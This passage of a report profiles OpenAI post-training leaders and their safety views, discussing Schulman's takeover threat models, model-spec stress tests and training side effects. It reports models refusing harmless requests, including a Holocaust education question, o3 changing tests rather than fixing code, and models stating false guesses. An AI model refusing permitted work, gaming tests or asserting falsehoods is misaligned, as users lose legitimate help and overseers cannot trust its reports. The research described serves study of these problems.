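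Some reports offered another explanation. *VP of Research Max Schwarzer Departs for Anthropic Amidst Pentagon Contract Controversy* (2026) said the announcement came "mere hours" after OpenAI formalised an agreement with the US Department of War, and presented the departure as part of a "values-driven migration" to Anthropic. The Times of India gave the same timing in its headline.

The timing is suggestive, but it is the only evidence that Schwarzer left in protest at the Pentagon agreement. He did not mention the Pentagon in the passages that exchange4media quoted. He praised Anthropic's values and wrote of supporting his friends there "at this important time". A reader who already suspects a protest can see one in those words, but he might have written the same on joining any company he admired. People seldom arrange a move between rival laboratories in an afternoon, so the agreement is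 unlikely to have been what first made him want to leave. It could have affected when he announced the move, or removed a last doubt.

### Who leads post-training now?

OpenAI has not publicly named a successor to Schwarzer. The best-known candidate is Yann Dubois. The podcaster Matt Turck introduced him in mid-2026 as co-lead of a team called Post-training Frontiers. Dubois previously co-authored Alpaca, an influential Stanford post-training project, and OpenAI lists him as a contributor to o1.

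Much of the old job seems to have passed to his team. In the interview, transcribed by thetranscriptdesk in *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, he explained that separate teams improve the model at particular kinds of work, such as coding. Post-training Frontiers decides which of their improvements go into the final model, then runs the main training. Perhaps half the teams have something ready for one release, and the others catch up in the next. His team also handles abilities that every use of the model depends on, including following instructions, memory and deciding how long to think about a question.

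Dubois described his team as "part of the post-training organization", so he was not claiming to run all of it, though choosing what goes into the model is a powerful role in post-training. He did not name his co-lead or say who was above them.

OpenAI's recruitment pages don't help with names either. *Researcher, Agentic Post-Training* (2026), posted in May, describes the Frontiers team as responsible for the post-training pipeline for the agents in Codex and ChatGPT. *Agent Post-Training, Personality* describes a group that works on how those agents communicate, handle disagreement and decide when to act unprompted. A separate team, Personal AGI, handles ChatGPT's default character. Chen had put personality under one post-training lead in August 2025, and about a year later OpenAI was recruiting for it in two teams.

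One person may still oversee all these teams under another title. It is at least as likely that the job Schulman and Zoph created has been split among several people who report to Chen or to someone just below him.

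## What have these leaders said about AI safety?

John Schulman has the most developed public position of the four. He thinks AI companies should release their models in small steps and be able to slow down together if progress gets ahead of safety. Max Schwarzer's main claim is that OpenAI made GPT-5 more honest by changing what its training rewarded. Schulman and Schwarzer both signed a July 2026 open letter asking for ways to pace AI development. Barret Zoph's and Liam Fedus's names do not appear on an early copy of the letter.

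### Schulman on misuse and takeover

In 2016 Schulman co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which papers such as *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) still cite. He was less worried about an AI takeover than his work on that paper might suggest. In a 2023 interview for the University of California, Berkeley, he told Manke that people should distinguish between two kinds of risk, one of which was misuse. He thought GPT-4 without safeguards could cause a lot of problems by giving people new ideas for doing harm and by helping with scams and spam, but he did not consider this an existential risk.

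The other was a "treacherous turn", in which an AI with its own goals waits until it is powerful enough and then tries to take over. Schulman thought this called for great care but was "quite unlikely", because RLHF taught the models of the time to write a single message that a human reader would approve of. He reasoned that they therefore had no long-term goals and no reason to change the outside world. He called the arguments that such models might be dangerous anyway "a little far-fetched".

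In his May 2024 interview with Patel, Schulman still thought RLHF felt "very safe", but he made an exception for models that carry out long sequences of actions with tools, which might have an incentive to do "a lot of wacky things" to get a good result. He found it hard to see why a model would take over the world to write a web app, but he thought an open-ended goal such as making money might lead to something nefarious. OpenAI now trains agents that work over many steps, so his 2023 argument no longer applies to much of what the company builds.

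### What to do if AGI came early

Patel asked what OpenAI would do if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in basically every area, arrived within a year. Schulman did not expect that, but he said it could be two or three years away. He guessed that AI would replace him at his job in "maybe five years". He expected quick gains from training models on longer projects, but thought the models might still lack a human expert's taste or ability to handle ambiguity.

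If AGI came much sooner than planned, he would want to slow training and deployment a little until the company was confident it could handle AGI safely. That might mean not training an even smarter version, keeping the model in an isolated environment, or limiting the scale of its release. "Our understanding is still rudimentary in a lot of ways," he said.

Schulman argued that without agreed limits on training or deployment, every company tries to stay ahead, and safety may suffer. One company can't achieve much by waiting if its rivals carry on. He thought an agreement was possible because only a few organisations can afford to train the largest models, but he wasn't sure how long it would last.

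When Patel kept asking what the companies would be waiting for during a pause, Schulman replied, "I don't have a good answer to that." He described a good outcome, in which researchers solve the technical problems of alignment well enough to deploy very capable systems that also resist catastrophic misuse. But he could not give a general test for when a system is safe enough. This is the biggest gap in his argument, because companies will find it hard to agree to a pause, and harder to stick to it, if nobody can say what would end it.

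He hoped to avoid a pause and preferred a series of small releases, each improving safety in step with capability, because holding everything back would create a "big buildup in potential energy". If capabilities jumped suddenly anyway, he wanted several layers of protection. Developers would test the model in simulated deployments more likely to go wrong than the real one, and would monitor it for signs of trouble after release. Releasing in small steps still relies on companies being able to stop when the next step looks dangerous, so it needs much the same coordination as a pause.

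Patel raised a similar problem about companies run by AI, which could push people out of their roles by outcompeting firms that keep people in charge. Schulman answered that governments would then have to require human involvement, and that either every country or every provider of AI models would have to agree. He also doubted that AI-run firms would be better in every way, since they might do well most of the time but fail badly in unusual situations. If so, making people liable for the damage would change the incentives.

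Schulman sat on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, but he resigned before it finished its review, so its recommendations are poor evidence of what he thought.

### The case for written rules

Schulman spoke to Patel shortly before OpenAI published its Model Spec. He described the document as work he had contributed to, but didn't say which parts were his. The Model Spec has to set out what a model should do when people want different things. Schulman named four groups with a stake: users, developers who build on OpenAI's models, OpenAI itself, and the rest of humanity. He added that the model might one day have a stake too.

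The rough rule was to follow the instructions of users and developers unless doing so harmed other people. Schulman wanted models to be "an extension of people's will" and not too paternalistic. He also wanted the document to work through difficult cases rather than offer only "nice sounding principles".

A company may not need such a document. Schulman acknowledged that a reward model learns preferences too subtle to put into a manual, but he guessed that a fairly long text could capture most of what a big collection of human comparisons contains. Outsiders can also read a text and point out mistakes, an advantage he did not mention.

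Schulman kept up this interest after leaving OpenAI. His Stanford HAI biography, from his time at Anthropic, lists better written specifications among his research interests, along with scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI when people can check only a little of its work or when it is better at the work than they are. One approach is to have AI help with the checking. For example, a second model might look for errors in a long program, so that a person has to judge only the errors it reports. Such methods are still mostly a research idea. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading lab using them in production.

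### Contradictions in the Model Spec

In 2025, while at Thinking Machines Lab, Schulman co-wrote a paper testing model specifications, the kind of document he had argued for. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight et al., 2025) searches for requests on which a specification gives unclear or contradictory guidance. Schulman was the fourth of five authors, and the paper does not describe his contribution.

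The researchers started with a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs and had AI models write requests that set the values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user wants a paragraph promising the board that a move to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. The researchers also made versions in which the user leans towards one side. This produced more than 410,000 requests, of which about 300,000 were clearly distinct.

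Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each of two values. Disagreement was measured by the standard deviation of the twelve scores for each value, using the larger of the two results, and 1.5 or more counted as high. For instance, if six models score 1 and six score 4, the standard deviation is 1.5. More than 70,000 requests produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

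Zhang and colleagues then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec. Three models from different companies acted as judges, and the majority decided. The judges found a problem with all five answers for 1.1% of requests in a random sample of 1,000, and for 5.1% of requests on which OpenAI's models disagreed strongly. When five quite different answers all violate the Spec, it may be impossible for any answer to comply.

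One contradiction that came up often was between the Model Spec's instruction to assume that users have good intentions and its restrictions on dangerous information. When a request could come from either a researcher or a criminal, a model breaks one of these rules whether it answers or refuses.

These figures are less precise than they look, because any two of the judges agreed only about 70% of the time. Zhang and colleagues reasonably take this as further evidence that the document is ambiguous, but it also means that some of the violations probably depend on how a judge reads the rules. More favorably for OpenAI, all five models passed on 76% of the random sample, even though the researchers had designed the requests to be difficult.

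### Side effects of post-training data

Clear rules don't help much if the training data teaches something else. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026), which Schulman also co-authored, studied behaviour that developers had taught their models by accident. Developers assemble post-training data from many separate collections, each meant to teach one thing, but a model may also learn unintended patterns in them, such as a link between a style of question and a type of answer. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13.

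To find more of these failures, the researchers built an automated search. It combined up to five simple features, such as "the query is in Russian", and had a model write prompts that fitted them. A judge scored the answers, and the next round favoured the features that had produced the worst ones. When the search targeted refusals of harmless requests, all of its final prompts for Haiku 4.5 got a refusal, against 1% of those for the larger Opus 4.5. Because the search was trying to cause failures, these rates don't show how often ordinary users meet them. When the researchers rephrased prompts and ran them again, the models typically still failed tens of percent of the time, so the failures were not just flukes of wording.

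They traced the causes in Tülu 3, a model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), has published all its training data. Tülu 3 sometimes answered formally worded questions with unwanted code. The word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in its training data, and 85% of those uses were in a single coding collection.

The best evidence concerns false corrections, in which a model rejects a true premise. About 250 training examples contained questions with false premises, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the correct response was that he did not. Tülu 3 then denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, although he did. When the researchers retrained the model with fewer of these examples, or added examples with true premises, it rejected fewer true facts. This shows that the training examples caused the false corrections, at least for one model and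 one habit. The researchers traced only the supervised fine-tuning data of an open model, and OpenAI's data could have different problems.

Small amounts of data can do good or harm in this way. A few dozen examples taught an early ChatGPT its own limits. In Tülu 3, 220 examples about the model's identity, out of 940,000, were enough to make it sometimes claim that Ai2 had also made other companies' models. Experts can't easily predict such effects either. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026), machine learning researchers correctly predicted the side effects of training data 63% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%.

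### Zoph and Fedus

The alignment work Zoph lists on his homepage was part of his team's job, and he does not reveal what he thinks about AI risk in either that list or his farewell note.

Fedus's point that reward models capture style better than correctness is relevant to safety, because a model that learns to please readers may mislead them. But it is a claim about training, and it does not show whether he worries about advanced AI or wants companies to slow down.

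### Schwarzer on GPT-5's honesty

Schwarzer described GPT-5's training in an interview on the model's launch day in August 2025. According to TBPN Digest's *Max Schwarzer on GPT-5's post-training breakthrough* (2025), an early version had fallen short of OpenAI's internal standard, and the team spent several months rebuilding post-training from scratch. He estimated that the rebuild improved the model as much as a tenfold increase in computing power for pre-training would have.

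He blamed false statements on a badly designed reward. OpenAI's earlier model o3 would state wrong information without signalling doubt. For GPT-5, the team changed the reward to penalise false assertions.

Some invented numbers show why that should help. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of guessing the answer to a question. It earns 1 point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing earns 0.2 points on average and admitting ignorance earns 0, so reinforcement learning teaches the model to guess. Over 100 such questions it would collect about 20 points and make 80 false statements. Now take away a point for each false statement. The average reward for guessing becomes

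0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6,

and "I don't know" is the better choice. More generally, if a false statement costs c points, guessing pays only when the chance of being right is above c / (1 + c). That is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 75% for a penalty of 3. A heavier penalty means fewer false statements, but the model also holds back more answers that would have been right.

The method depends on a grader that can recognise a false statement, which is easier for a calendar date than for advice about a marriage. Schwarzer applied the same thinking to reward hacking and to safety, where the aim was to be as helpful as possible without producing anything genuinely harmful. OpenAI's o3 had sometimes changed tests instead of fixing the faulty code they were meant to check, a modest example of the odd behaviour Schulman had expected from models with tools. Schwarzer said GPT-5 did this far less. He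 also described an effort to train against sycophancy, a few months after the GPT-4o episode.

The reasoning is sound, but Schwarzer was promoting his own team's product, and TBPN Digest reports no error rates from him. Research on a later model from his team suggests that the safety aim was hard to meet. Murray and colleagues searched for harmless requests that GPT-5.1 would refuse, and it refused every prompt the search settled on. They also show the model refusing a legitimate educational question about the Holocaust.

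OpenAI's models were still guessing in November 2026, when the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Astra, at its maximum effort setting, guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. Schwarzer was comparing GPT-5 with o3 and had left OpenAI eight months before the test, so this result doesn't refute him. The figure also excludes the questions the model got right. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 6 of the other 10 would score 60%, although only 6% of its responses were false. Still, Artificial Analysis had measured a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October, so a leading model does not have to guess this much.

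### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter warning that AI might soon automate AI research and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing this work deliberately. They did not call for an immediate pause.

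Schulman is listed first among the signatories. In a comment, he wrote that the letter helps establish "common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". This is close to what he told Patel two years earlier, but more urgent. He added that he would like companies to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

Schwarzer signed as a member of Anthropic's technical staff. A copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved on 28 July includes his name and those of Mark Chen and Yann Dubois, both of OpenAI.

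Neither Zoph nor Fedus is among the 867 people named in that copy. Either man could have signed anonymously, as 267 people in that copy did, or later, since the total had grown from 1,134 to 1,324 by the time Willison (2026) wrote about the letter on 2 August. Zoph had also left OpenAI the month before, and may not have been working for any AI company when the letter came out.
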